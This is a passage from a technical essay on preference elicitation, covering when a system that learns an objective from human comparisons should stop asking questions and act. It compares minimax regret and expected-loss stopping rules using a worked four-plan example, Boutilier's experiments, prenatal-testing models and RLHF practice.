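# When to stop asking and act: minimax regret, expected loss and satisficing for objectives learned from human comparisons

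## What a system must decide when it learns an objective from comparisons

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to find out what they want, so that a computer system can choose or recommend something for them. Decision analysts have worked on it since at least the 1970s, and AI researchers took it up in earnest around 2000. Developers now use a version of it to train large language models. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the model to give answers more like the ones people pick.

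A system represents a person's preferences as an objective, a function that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Economists call this a utility function. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error which actions work best, it is called a reward function and scores states and actions. Few people can write down their own objective. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, point out that different techniques for measuring utilities give very different results for the same person, and that many people contradict themselves even after training. So systems tend to ask easier questions, such as which of two options the person prefers.

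Each answer narrows the objective down a little and takes some of the person's time and patience. Eventually the system has to stop asking and act with incomplete information about the objective. Decision analysis offers three families of rules for when to stop: when the worst possible loss is small (minimax regret), when another question is not worth the time and patience it would take (expected loss), or when some option is good enough (satisficing).

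### Four plans and one unknown weight

Suppose an assistant must pick one of four plans for someone, each with a score for speed and a score for care. Plan D leaves things as they are. The person's objective is a weighted average of the two scores, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on care. The assistant has all the scores but not w, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Speed, care | Value | w = 0 | w = 0.375 | w = 1 |
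|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 10w | 0 | 3.75 | 10 |
| B | 0, 6 | 6 − 6w | 6 | 3.75 | 0 |
| C | 6, 2 | 2 + 4w | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| D | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A and B tie at w = 0.375. A is the best plan above that weight, and B is the best below it. C and D are not the best at any weight, though at the tie C is worth only 0.25 less than A and B. Whether a plan that is never best can still be a sensible choice while w is unknown depends on the decision rule.

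### Questions, and what the answers leave open

In a comparison query, the system asks the person which of two options they prefer. If the person picks A over C, and the answer reflects their true preference, then 10w is greater than 2 + 4w, so w is above 1/3. The feasible set contains every objective consistent with the answers so far. Here it starts as every w from 0 to 1, and that answer narrows it to every w above 1/3.

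Each pair of plans splits the range of w at one fixed value: C and D at 0.25, A and D at 0.3, A and C at 1/3, A and B at 0.375, B and C at 0.4, and B and D at 0.5. So no comparison among these four plans can distinguish w = 0.6 from w = 0.9.

A standard-gamble query offers the person a choice between one outcome for sure and a lottery between a very good outcome and a very bad one. In a typical medical example from Chajewska and colleagues, the person imagines having a condition that limits their activities and says whether they would take a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. On a scale where death is 0 and a cure is 1, someone who refuses the pill at p = 0.9 values life with the condition at 0.9 or more.

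The assistant can add two imaginary outcomes to the four plans, one scoring 10 on both speed and care and one scoring 0 on both. These are worth 10 and 0 whatever w is. The assistant can then offer the person a choice between A for sure and a lottery with a 70% chance of the first outcome and a 30% chance of the second. The lottery is worth 7 on average and A is worth 10w, so a person who takes A has a w above 0.7. The assistant can split the range of possible values of w at any point by changing the odds.

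People find questions about gambles hard to answer. The traditional interview repeats the gamble with new odds until the person switches, which takes a long time and moves the questions towards the point of indifference, where answers are least reliable. But gambles simplify computation, which is partly why they are popular in this literature. Each answer bounds the value of a single outcome, so the system can treat each value separately. A comparison links the values of two outcomes, and Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) explain in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* that this rules out the shortcut.

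Unlike the feasible set, a posterior shows which objectives are likely. It is the probability distribution over objectives given the answers so far. Computing it requires a starting distribution, the prior, which must be justified. Chajewska and colleagues estimated theirs from the utility functions of 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal testing. This seems reasonable where such a database exists. Boutilier and colleagues doubt that it generalises, because good priors over the utilities of a wide class of users are hard to develop, whereas simple bounds are much easier to obtain.

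All this takes the answers at face value, and people slip. The simplest model of noisy answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Writing u for the person's objective, it sets

P(person picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))))

This is a logistic function of the difference in value. At w = 0.5, plan A is worth 5 and B is worth 3, so the person picks A about 88% of the time. At w = 0.4, the difference shrinks to 0.4 and the person picks A about 60% of the time. At w = 0.375, the probability is 50%. The formula uses only differences, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predicted choices, and comparisons can never determine an objective's zero point. Researchers often multiply the difference by a number that represents how closely a given person's choices track their objective. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the model "deliberately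 minimal" and recommends it for the simple training loss it yields, without claiming that it covers every way preferences vary.

Under this model, no answer rules out any value of w. Suppose the person picks A over B. If w were 0.3, they would still pick A 23% of the time, so their answer makes 0.3 less likely but still possible. A strict feasible set would have excluded 0.3, which is why wrong answers matter so much for any guarantee that relies on such a set.

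### Regret, and why partial knowledge is usually enough

Regret, under a given objective, is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one. If the assistant picks C, the regret is 10 − 6 = 4 when w is 1 and 0.25 when w is 0.375. The true regret is the regret under the person's actual objective, which the assistant cannot compute because it does not know w. Every stopping rule therefore uses a substitute, such as the largest possible regret over a feasible set or the average regret under a posterior.

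Regret also explains why these systems use numbers instead of only ranking the options. As Boutilier and colleagues observe, a system that may have to settle for less than the best option needs a measure of how much worse its choice is. A ranking is enough to identify the best option, but it does not give the size of that difference.

A system that judges its choices by regret can leave much of the objective unknown. An assistant that knows only that w is above 0.375 can take A with zero regret, whether w is 0.6 or 0.9. One truthful answer to "A or B?" is therefore enough to make the choice, even though it may leave w anywhere in a range more than half as wide as the original. A truthful "C over D" also narrows the range, to weights above 0.25, but either A or B could still be the better choice. Errors close to the switching point also cause little regret. At w = 0.35, the regret from taking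 A instead of B is 0.4.

Larger problems have more outcomes that a system can ignore. Boutilier and colleagues list those that cannot occur in the case at hand and those that are provably worse than others given the information so far. They add that a near-optimal decision often needs only a fraction of the information that the optimal one would. The prenatal-testing model of Chajewska and colleagues had 108 possible outcomes. Their system reached its looser stopping threshold after an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its tighter one after 5.9 to 9.0.

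More recent simulations support the same conclusion. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, simulated choices among 15 alternatives, which have 105 possible pairwise comparisons. Their procedure re-ranks the alternatives after every answer, then asks for a comparison between the top-ranked alternative and the highest-ranked one not yet compared with it. With 45 comparisons, it found the best alternative in 85.9%, 75.2% and 65.2% of runs at three increasing levels of noise. Using all 105 comparisons gave 85.5%, 76.1% and 67.5%.

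They also tried a design that picks questions to make the whole set of scores as accurate as possible. After 30 comparisons among the 15 alternatives, it found the winner less often than the leader-focused procedure, by roughly five to eight percentage points, and at the middle noise level it did no better than random questions. The exact percentages should not carry much weight, because the people were simulated and their errors follow the statistical model that the method assumes. The gap between estimating all the scores well and choosing well is harder to dismiss. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) makes the general point that when a method seeks information for its own sake, often only a small part of that information bears on the decision.

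### Which question, when to stop, what to choose

A system that learns an objective from comparisons makes three decisions: which question to ask next, whether to stop asking, and which option to take once it stops. These decisions are easy to conflate because a single quantity can drive all three. The system of Chajewska and colleagues, for example, bases them all on one posterior. It asks the question with the highest value of information, meaning the expected gain in the value of the decision that follows. It stops when the expected loss falls below a threshold, then recommends the option with the highest expected value.

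The assistant need not use the same criterion to choose a question, decide when to stop and pick a plan. Suppose the person has time for only one question. The assistant asks "C or D?" and the person answers "C", so w is above 0.25, where either A or B may be best. Neither the reason for asking that question nor the reason for stopping determines which plan to take.

Statisticians who study best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best of several options from noisy trials, define the rules for sampling, stopping and deciding separately. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016), for example, defines a strategy as a combination of these three rules. *Fixed-Confidence Guarantees for Bayesian Best-Arm Identification* (2019) shows that sampling rules based on a posterior work with either a Bayesian stopping rule or a classical statistical test, and it favours the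 test in practice because the test takes less computation.

*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, by Wang and Boutilier, provides the clearest case in preference elicitation for using different kinds of rules to choose options and questions. Their system chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, without using probabilities. They also tried a worst-case rule for questions, which picks the question whose less helpful answer lowers maximum regret the most. In simulated auctions with outcome values between 0 and 1, this rule stalled after at most five questions in every run, with maximum regret still averaging 0.8. It stalled because every available question had at least one possible answer that would leave maximum regret unchanged, so no question looked worth asking.

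A rule that weighted the two possible answers by their probability under a simple prior brought the average guarantee below 0.1 within 20 questions. The rule used the prior only to choose questions, so a bad prior would have made the person answer some extra questions but could not have made the guarantee on the final choice false.

A system can also fix the number of comparisons before it sees any answers, as in one version of the problem studied in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), and then recommend the option with the highest worst-case value. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek use separate software components to pick questions and to monitor whether to stop, so a designer can replace either without changing the other. Their software also reports why it stopped. This matters because between 30% and 72% of runs in their simulations ended when the question budget ran out, before the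 system had met its own standard for a safe choice.

### How reward learning usually goes today

The best-known use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence for language models. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. Next they collect a batch of comparisons in which annotators say which of two responses to a prompt is better. They fit a reward model to these, usually by finding the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable under Bradley–Terry. Finally they train the policy, which for a language model is the probability it gives to each possible response, to score highly under the reward model. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because a policy that moves too far may exploit the reward model's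 flaws. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly, and some take their labels from another AI system instead of from people.

Researchers have studied at length how to choose which question to ask. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original 2017 version of the method kept several reward predictors and asked about the pairs on which they disagreed most. Liu and colleagues review many later criteria, most of which aim at an accurate reward model. One of these criteria favours pairs whose reward gap is most uncertain. By that standard, "A or B?" remains an attractive question even when w is known to be either 0.6 or 0.9, because the gap could be 3.6 or 8.4, although A is the better choice in both cases.

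Researchers give much less thought to when to stop asking. The annotation budget usually decides it, and both Liu and colleagues and *UBP2* (2026), which applies comparisons to control tasks, start from a limited number of queries. When a paper does mention a stopping condition, it may apply to something other than the queries. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) stops fitting its reward model once the training loss has changed by less than 10% on three steps in a row. This is a sensible guard against overfitting, but it doesn't measure how much the person would lose if the system asked nothing further.

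The policy normally trains against a single fitted reward function, so most of the remaining uncertainty about the objective is lost before the final choice. Developers do test reward models, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking how often the models predict new comparisons correctly, whether their stated probabilities are well calibrated, and how the trained policy behaves. The first check can miss differences that affect the decision. Suppose the person's true w is 0.39. Fitted weights of 0.36 and 0.41 each put five of the six pairs of plans in the right order, but 0.36 leads the assistant to B, at a regret of 0.24, while 0.41 leads it to A.

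## Stopping when the worst possible loss is small: minimax regret

Under the minimax regret rule, an assistant keeps all the weights that agree with the person's answers instead of fitting a single one. It rates each plan by its max regret, the most the person could lose, under any objective in the feasible set, by getting that plan instead of the best one. It favours the plan with the smallest max regret and stops asking once that regret falls below a threshold. As long as the person's objective is in the feasible set, they are guaranteed to lose no more than that plan's max regret.

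### From naval shells to users' preferences

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a minimax principle in 1939 for people who must act without knowing the true state of the world. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), he rejected the philosophy of giving those states prior probabilities, and thought it reasonable to choose the action whose largest expected loss was smallest. The question of when to stop came from the US Navy, where Captain Garret Schuyler complained in early 1943 that tests of naval shells were too long and too costly, since a seasoned expert could see after a few thousand or even a few hundred rounds that one method of firing was better. By April Wald had devised a test in which the experimenter decides after every observation whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or observe again, so the length of the test depends on the results.

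Leonard Savage restated the principle in terms of regret in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954). His rule is to choose the act whose largest possible loss is smallest, where "loss" means regret. He avoided the word "regret" because it sounded emotional and suggested that the person would always find out what they had missed. Wald had used "loss" to mean negative income, which ignores what the other acts would have brought in, and Savage considered that version indefensible here. Applied to income, the rule becomes maximin, which would give the person plan D because D is worth 3 whatever w is.

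Savage later gave up on the rule. In his preface to the second edition, he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and held that personal probabilities were the best approach to the subject. This reflects the standard complaint against minimax regret, which is that someone who is unsure can always form their own probabilities, so preparing for the worst case looks too cautious.

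Around 2001, researchers began to apply minimax regret to uncertainty about what users want. In Savage's problems, people know what they want but are unsure about the world, whereas in the problems Boutilier and colleagues study, the system has a full description of the options but lacks the user's utility function. They call it incontrovertible that a system deciding for many users will be uncertain about what each of them wants, so the only question is how to represent that uncertainty. The advice to consult one's own probabilities is less persuasive here, because a designer would have to supply them for people the designer has never met.

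### Three definitions and a hedge

The definition has three layers. Write U for the feasible set, u for an objective in it, and x and y for options.

- Pairwise max regret: PMR(x, y) = the maximum over u in U of u(y) − u(x)
- Max regret: MR(x) = the maximum over y of PMR(x, y)
- Minimax regret: MMR = the minimum over x of MR(x)

These can be read as a game against an imaginary adversary. The system picks x. The adversary then picks an objective that fits the person's answers, and the option y that is best under that objective, to make the loss from choosing x instead of y as large as possible. The adversary's pick is the witness for x.

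The difference in value between any two of the four plans is linear in w, so for w from 0 to 1 it is largest at w = 0 or w = 1. Each cell in the table below gives the pairwise max regret of choosing the plan on the left when the person could have had the plan at the top.

| Chosen plan | A | B | C | D | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
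| D | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The assistant chooses C, and minimax regret is 4. C is not the best plan at any weight, but it is never far behind. Its two witnesses sit at opposite ends of the range: B is better by 4 at w = 0 and A is better by 4 at w = 1. Choosing A or B outright would be a bet on w. (The choice can also depend on which other options are on the table, which is one of the standing objections to the rule.)

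The assistant could do slightly better by choosing at random between A and B. Savage gives the example of a library user who cannot decide between two detective stories and flips a coin, and he calls the result a mixed act. Suppose the assistant takes A with probability 5/8 and B with probability 3/8. The mixture is worth 2.25 + 4w on average. Its regret is 3.75 at both ends of the range and smaller in between, so the worst-case regret falls from 4 to 3.75. The mixture is also worth 0.25 more than C at every w.

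However, that figure is an average over the coin toss. After the toss the person has either A, with a possible regret of 6, or B, with a possible regret of 10. Savage adds that mixing cannot appeal to anyone who assigns probabilities to the unknown, since an average never exceeds the largest value in it. If the expected value of w is 0.6, then A is worth 6, B is worth 2.4 and the mixture is worth 4.65. Boutilier and colleagues minimise maximum regret over single options, and the assistant will do the same.

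### Ask, update, stop

The elicitation loop is short:

1. Compute minimax regret over the current feasible set, and the option that achieves it.
2. If minimax regret is below the stopping threshold, take that option.
3. Otherwise ask a question, and remove every objective that contradicts the answer.
4. Go back to step 1.

The designer has to choose the threshold, which Boutilier and colleagues call an "acceptable level". They mention two ways to set it. The designer can require zero, so that the system stops only when it has a provably optimal option, or can let it stop when further improvement no longer justifies more interaction. With a threshold of 5, the assistant takes C without asking anything, but with a threshold of 1 it has to ask. The question "A or B?" then brings minimax regret to 0, whichever way the person answers.

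With four plans, the assistant can fill in the whole table. It could not do this for the car-rental problem that Boutilier and colleagues used as a test, which has 61,917,360,000 possible configurations. They instead use constraint generation, in which the system compares options against a short list of rivals and adds to the list only when necessary. Suppose the list for the four plans starts with only A. The best choice against A is A itself, with regret 0. But the witness for A is B, at a regret of 6, so the system adds B to the list. The best choice against A and B together is C, with a max regret of 4. C's max regret against all four plans is also 4, so the system chooses C without ever adding C or D to the list.

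At every stage, the regret against the short list is a lower bound on minimax regret, and the current candidate's max regret is an upper bound. A system that runs out of time can therefore stop early and still offer the upper bound as a guarantee. For car rental, the method needed 63 rivals out of almost 62 billion and took 15 seconds. For a house-buying problem with about 48 million configurations, it needed seven rivals and took half a second.

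### Halving the largest gap

The simplest way to pick questions is to treat elicitation as measurement. The system keeps an upper and a lower bound on each parameter of the objective. It picks the parameter whose bounds are furthest apart and uses a standard gamble to ask whether the true value is above their midpoint, so either answer halves the gap.

This strategy has a proven limit on the number of questions it needs. An option's value is the sum of several parts, such as the value of a car's size and the value of its safety features. The total span, m, is the sum of the widest parameter gap in each part. The option with the highest upper bound cannot be worth less than that bound minus m, and no rival can be worth more than the bound. Its max regret is therefore at most m, and so is minimax regret. With n parameters, every n questions cut the total span at least in half, so n log₂(m/e)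 questions are enough to bring minimax regret down to e. With 10 parameters and a target of one sixteenth of the initial span, the limit is 10 × 4 = 40 questions. Boutilier and colleagues show that some problems do need this many questions, for example when all the gaps are equal and the person can combine attributes freely.

The four plans have only one unknown parameter, so the strategy amounts to bisecting the range of w with gambles. Here is what happens if the person's w is 0.45:

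| Latest answer | Range of w | Plan chosen | Minimax regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | C | 4 | 0.7 |
| Below 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | B | 2 | 1.2 |
| Above 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | C | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Above 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.5 | A | 0 | 0 |

Minimax regret never rises, because an answer can only remove objectives from the feasible set. It limits the true regret, which can still rise after an answer. In this example, the first answer halves the limit from 4 to 2, but an assistant that stopped there would serve this person worse than one that had asked nothing.

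### Asking about the chosen option and its witness

Halving the largest gap can waste questions on values that don't affect the choice. The current-solution strategy asks only about the two options that define the current minimax regret, the chosen one and its witness. The system picks the parameter with the widest gap among those that contribute to either option's value, and asks about the midpoint of that gap. If the answer raises a lower bound for the chosen option or lowers an upper bound for the witness, the pairwise regret between the two shrinks, and minimax regret usually does too. The opposite answer leaves that pairwise regret unchanged, although it may help later.

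With comparison queries the strategy is even simpler, since the system just asks the person which of the two options they prefer. If they prefer the chosen option, the adversary's objective is ruled out. That objective remains feasible if they prefer the witness, but their answer still tends to shrink the feasible set substantially.

In the four-plan example, the assistant has chosen C and can use A as the witness, so it asks "A or C?", which splits the range at w = 1/3. If the person picks C, minimax regret drops to 0 and the assistant takes B rather than C, because anyone who cares little enough about speed to prefer C to A will like B better still. If the person picks A, minimax regret falls to 2/3 with A as the choice. The assistant would then stop if its threshold were 1. If the threshold were below 2/3, it would ask "A or B?", since B is now the witness, and either answer would show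 which plan to take.

The current-solution strategy always includes the current hedge in its question, so it can need two questions where "A or B?" alone would have been enough. Viappiani and Boutilier analyse systems that recommend a set of options and let the person pick from it. They show that, under very general circumstances, the best set to recommend is also the best choice query to ask. Here the best pair of plans to recommend is A and B, since one or the other is best at every weight, so "A or B?" is the better question.

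Unless minimax regret is already zero, either answer to a current-solution comparison is consistent with the person's earlier answers. People therefore never contradict themselves when answering these comparisons, but the system also cannot use contradictions to detect mistaken answers.

Boutilier and colleagues used gambles in their own experiments and only predicted that the strategy would work well with comparisons. Evidence on comparisons comes from *Eliciting Bid Taker Non-price Preferences in (Combinatorial) Auctions*, by Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields, which simulated 100 buyers choosing among suppliers' bids. In these simulations, the first few comparisons between the chosen allocation and its witness reduced max regret very quickly.

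Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) report more mixed results in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*. Their questions cover a few attributes at a time and hold the related ones fixed, because people have trouble weighing more than five or six attributes at once. On a car-rental problem, most of their strategies cut minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The strategy that used only comparisons of a few attributes at a time did worse, although comparisons were very effective for about the first ten questions. This is probably because a comparison shows which of two values is higher without limiting how far apart they are, and regret depends on that difference. Only the strategies that also asked about gambles involving complete cars reduced minimax regret to zero.

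*RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) applies both the loop and the current-solution comparison to problems with too many solutions to list, such as planning a tour of 300 cities under seven conflicting objectives. It generates a small population of promising tours, asks for comparisons until minimax regret within that population falls below the threshold, and then breeds a new population around the winner. It needed at most 25 questions on tours of that size, while an earlier interactive method needed 30 to 60 on smaller problems. The guarantee is weaker than in the original loop because *RIGA* calculates regret only against the tours it has generated.

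### Why worst-case questions stall

Since the final choice guards against the worst case, it seems natural to choose questions the same way. Wang and Boutilier tried a worst-case rule that scores each question by its less helpful answer and stops if no question would improve on the current minimax regret.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a person must choose among X, Y and Z, and each could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Minimax regret is 1, since whichever option the system takes might be worth 0 while another is worth 1. The system considers asking whether X is worth more than 0.5. After a yes, it could take X with a max regret of 0.5. After a no, minimax regret would still be 1, because Y might be worth 0 and Z worth 1, or the other way round. For every cut-off and each of the three options, one answer leaves minimax regret at 1. By this rule, no question is worth asking,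 so the system stops without asking any.

An answer can be useful even if it brings no immediate improvement. If the system learns that X and Y are each worth no more than 0.5, it can take Z with a max regret of 0.5, but neither answer alone is enough. The rule is myopic. It scores each question only by its own effect, so it wrongly treats such answers as worthless.

The same thing happened in Wang and Boutilier's simulated auctions, where the rule stalled within five questions. At that point the guarantee averaged 0.8 and true regret averaged 0.3, so the choices were poor, but much less so than the guarantee suggested.

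Their first remedy, averaging the improvement over the two answers, stalls in a different way. In the example, a yes to "Is X worth more than l?" lowers minimax regret by l and a no doesn't lower it, so the average improvement is l/2, which is largest at l = 1. But X cannot be worth more than 1, so the person can only say no. The system learns nothing and picks the same question again. In the auctions, averaging left the guarantee at 0.18 after 40 questions, which was worse than picking questions at random.

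Their second remedy, expected improvement, weights each answer by its probability. If X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of a yes is 1 − l, so the expected improvement is l(1 − l). This is largest at l = 0.5, where the person is equally likely to answer yes or no. Wang and Boutilier prove that as long as minimax regret is above zero, some question has a positive expected improvement, and that at least one answer to the best such question lowers minimax regret.

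### How many questions the guarantee takes

Wang and Boutilier tested expected improvement on an agent that bids for three goods in separate auctions. It can place a low, medium or high bid on each, which gives 27 possible decisions. The agent knows each bid's price and chance of winning, but not how much its user values each of the eight bundles of goods that could result. Two goods may be worth more together than apart. Over 40 simulated users, the average guarantee fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. True regret fell much faster, to under 10% after five questions and close to zero after 20.

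They also tested the effect of using the wrong probabilities to choose questions. In a flight-booking task with 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco, they clustered the simulated users' tastes around a central point. A system with a rough model of that cluster reached zero true regret within four questions in every run. A system that assumed all tastes were equally likely also reduced regret very quickly, but it needed more questions.

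Boutilier and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 45 simulated users for each problem. For car rental, they set the initial bounds so that minimax regret started at about 18% of the value of the best car. The current-solution strategy brought it below 2% after 80 questions, and almost to zero within 160. In the house-buying problem, minimax regret started at 40% and fell below 5% in about 120 questions. Halving the largest gap, the strategy with the proven bound, did much worse on car rental. It ignores which cars exist, so it asked many questions about combinations that no one could rent.

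They compared the current-solution strategy with an exhaustive method on problems small enough for the exhaustive method to be practical. That method calculates the average effect of every midpoint question before choosing one. The two reduced regret at almost the same rate, which suggests that the current-solution strategy is nearly as effective, at least compared with other methods that look one question ahead.

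Computing time was manageable too. The current-solution strategy took 83 seconds per question on car rental, but cutting the calculation off after five seconds produced questions that were almost as good. In an even faster strategy, the system asks about the option with the highest possible value and the one with the highest guaranteed value. This took 0.1 seconds per question and performed almost identically in the house-buying problem. It does not calculate minimax regret, though, so the system still has to do that from time to time to check whether it can stop.

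All of these experiments used simulated users who answered every question correctly. The results are good evidence that correct answers reduce regret quickly, even in very large problems, but the experiments did not test whether people would be willing to answer 80 questions about a rental car or would answer them all correctly. One wrong answer can remove the person's true objective from the feasible set. Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 questions may be a lot for an ordinary consumer choice, but consider the number more than reasonable when the stakes are high.

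### The case for a guarantee

Boutilier and colleagues give several reasons to use minimax regret instead of adopting a prior and choosing the option with the highest expected value. One is that a good prior is hard to find. Another is that utility functions are complicated, so a system that maintains a probability distribution over them has to approximate. They argue that this undermines the practical value of a method whose main attraction is that it is correct in theory. Bounds are much easier to maintain than a distribution.

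A second reason is that max regret is an upper bound on the expected loss under every prior. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so plan C has an expected loss of at most 4 under any distribution of w between 0 and 1. Two people can both accept this bound even if they disagree completely about which weights are likely.

The third reason is that a nearly optimal average result is "cold comfort" to a user whose own recommendation turns out badly. Boutilier and colleagues report that this has caused friction with clients in procurement, where companies use software to choose among suppliers' bids. These clients do not want to miss savings, even if the odds of doing so are low. If they might be missing some, they want a firm limit on how much more they could have saved by answering further questions.

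Their reply to the charge that minimax regret is too cautious is largely empirical. The worst possible loss is worrying only while the system knows very little. If a modest number of questions reduces that loss to 2% of the best option's value, there is little left to be cautious about. This is persuasive if the person is willing to answer that many questions, but it doesn't help a system that must act after two or three, when the worst case may still determine the choice.

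Guaranteeing low regret also takes more questions than achieving it. In the three-good auctions, true regret was already below 10% after five questions, but the guaranteed bound took up to 20 to reach the same level. Most of those later questions went into proving that the choice was good rather than improving it. The guarantee also depends on the initial bounds, which Boutilier and colleagues chose themselves. They drew the simulated users' utilities from inside those bounds, but a real user's values could lie outside them, and the guarantee would then be false from the start.

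Proving that the worst possible loss is small seems most likely to be worth the effort in procurement. In the auctions that Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields describe, a buyer cares about cost and other features, such as the number of suppliers. Few buyers will commit to exact trade-offs, partly because their departments disagree: the finance chief wants low cost, marketing wants punctual deliveries and the plant managers want few suppliers. The buyer's objective is measured in money, so max regret is too, and the company can compare it directly with the cost of more deliberation. Once max regret is small enough, the departments can stop negotiating over the weights, because settling them would provably gain the company very little.

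## Stopping when another question is not worth its cost: expected loss

Max regret gives equal importance to a weight that almost nobody has and a weight that half the population has. An assistant with a posterior can account for that difference by choosing the plan with the highest mean value. It can also compare a question's value of information with its cost.

Suppose every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each plan's value is linear in w, so its mean value is its value at w = 0.5, which is 5 for A, 4 for C, and 3 for both B and D. The assistant therefore takes A, whereas under minimax regret it would take C. C is never far behind the best plan, but comparing means puts no extra weight on avoiding large shortfalls.

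### Two ways to decide when to stop

Write p for the posterior, E for an average over p, q for a question and r for one of its possible answers.

- Expected loss of x: EL(x) = E[max over y of u(y) − u(x)]
- Value of information of q: VOI(q) = Σ P(r) × (max over x of E[u(x) | r]) − max over x of E[u(x)], summing over the answers r

The option with the highest mean value, x*, also has the lowest expected loss, because the best option's value does not depend on which option the system takes. Under one rule, the system stops asking when EL(x*) falls below a threshold. Under the other, it stops when no available question q has a VOI(q) greater than its cost, c(q).

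Chajewska and colleagues use the threshold. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) counts a question as worthwhile if its value of information exceeds its cost, which can include the time and mental effort of answering.

In the four-plan example, A falls short of the best plan only when w is below 0.375, where B is better by 6 − 16w. A's expected loss is the average of this shortfall over all weights, which is 6 × 0.375 − 8 × 0.375² = 1.125.

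Suppose the assistant asks "A or B?". The person picks A with probability 0.625, in which case the mean of w is 0.6875 and A is worth 6.875. They pick B with probability 0.375, in which case the mean of w is 0.1875 and B is worth 4.875. The probability-weighted average of these two values is 6.125. Without the question, the assistant would have chosen A, worth 5, so the question is worth 1.125.

It is no coincidence that the two figures match. A's expected loss is what the assistant would gain, on average, by learning w exactly, and "A or B?" is as good as learning w exactly when the only decision is which plan to take. The other comparisons are worth slightly less:

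| Question | Splits w at | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| B or C? | 0.4 | 1.12 |
| A or C? | 1/3 | 1.11 |
| A or D? | 0.3 | 1.08 |
| B or D? | 0.5 | 1 |
| C or D? | 0.25 | 1 |

After any of these questions, the assistant takes B if w is below the split and A if it is above. Even "C or D?" is worth 1, although the assistant would never take either of those plans. A gamble that splits w at 0.8 is worth nothing, because the answer would narrow the range of w without changing the choice. If w is below 0.8, its mean is 0.4, and A is still the better plan, at 4 against 3.6 for B.

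Since expected loss is the value of knowing everything, no question or series of questions can be worth more than that. If expected loss is below the cost of the cheapest question, the system can safely stop without looking further ahead. Above that level, the two rules can lead to different choices. At a cost of 1.2 per question, an assistant that compares value with cost would take A immediately, while one with an expected-loss threshold of 1 would ask a question first.

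### When a question costs 2

Suppose each question costs the person 2, in the same unit as the plans' values. The best question is worth only 1.125, so the assistant takes A without asking. An assistant that weighed the fall in minimax regret against the cost would ask, because "A or B?" lowers minimax regret from 4 to 0, and that fall of 4 is more than the cost of 2.

If the assistant asks, the person always gets the best plan but loses 2 by answering the question. If it takes A without asking, the person loses 1.125 on average, but the actual loss depends on their w. It is zero when w is above 0.375 and rises to 6 when w is 0. People with a w below 0.25 lose more than 2, so they would have been better off with the question.

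Even judged by averages, the cautious assistant has some reason to ask. Without the question it would have taken C, which has a mean value of 4. Asking raises the mean slightly, to 6.125 − 2 = 4.125. From a Bayesian point of view, the assistant's mistake is to compare asking with C when A, with a mean value of 5, was available.

This calculation relies on the uniform prior. The regret from C is at most 4 under any distribution of weights, but the expected regret of 1.125 from A can change with the distribution. If most people who used the assistant had weights near 0, the average regret from taking A without asking would be nearly 6, but the assistant would still calculate 1.125.

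### Prenatal testing with a prior from 51 women

Chajewska and colleagues based their prior on real people. Clinics often used one "universal" utility function for all patients, which led them to recommend prenatal testing to every woman over 35. In the model that Chajewska and colleagues analysed, the best course of action depends considerably on the individual woman, especially on how she feels about having a child with Down's syndrome and about a miscarriage.

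In the model, the woman first chooses chorionic villus sampling, amniocentesis or no test. After any result, she decides whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more, but it is more accurate and available earlier. An outcome combines the type of test, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she later had a successful pregnancy. Excluding combinations that are impossible, extremely unlikely or absent from medical practice leaves more than 70 of the 108.

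The researchers estimated the prior from four fifths of the 51 women and tested the system on the remaining fifth, rotating the groups and repeating the test for each possible age. They assumed that utilities don't change with age because the database was too small to show whether they do. It was also too small to estimate reliably how one utility varies with another, so the researchers treated the utilities as independent, although they thought it quite likely that a woman's utilities for two outcomes involving Down's syndrome would be correlated.

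An exact calculation of expected loss would be impractical here, because the system would have to find the region of utility functions in which each strategy is best. It uses a Monte Carlo estimate instead:

1. Draw a utility function at random from the posterior.
2. Find the best strategy for that utility function.
3. Subtract the value of the currently recommended strategy under the same function.
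4. Repeat, and average the differences.

A standard inequality gives the number of draws sufficient for a chosen precision. The method needs only random samples from the posterior, so it works with many kinds of distribution.

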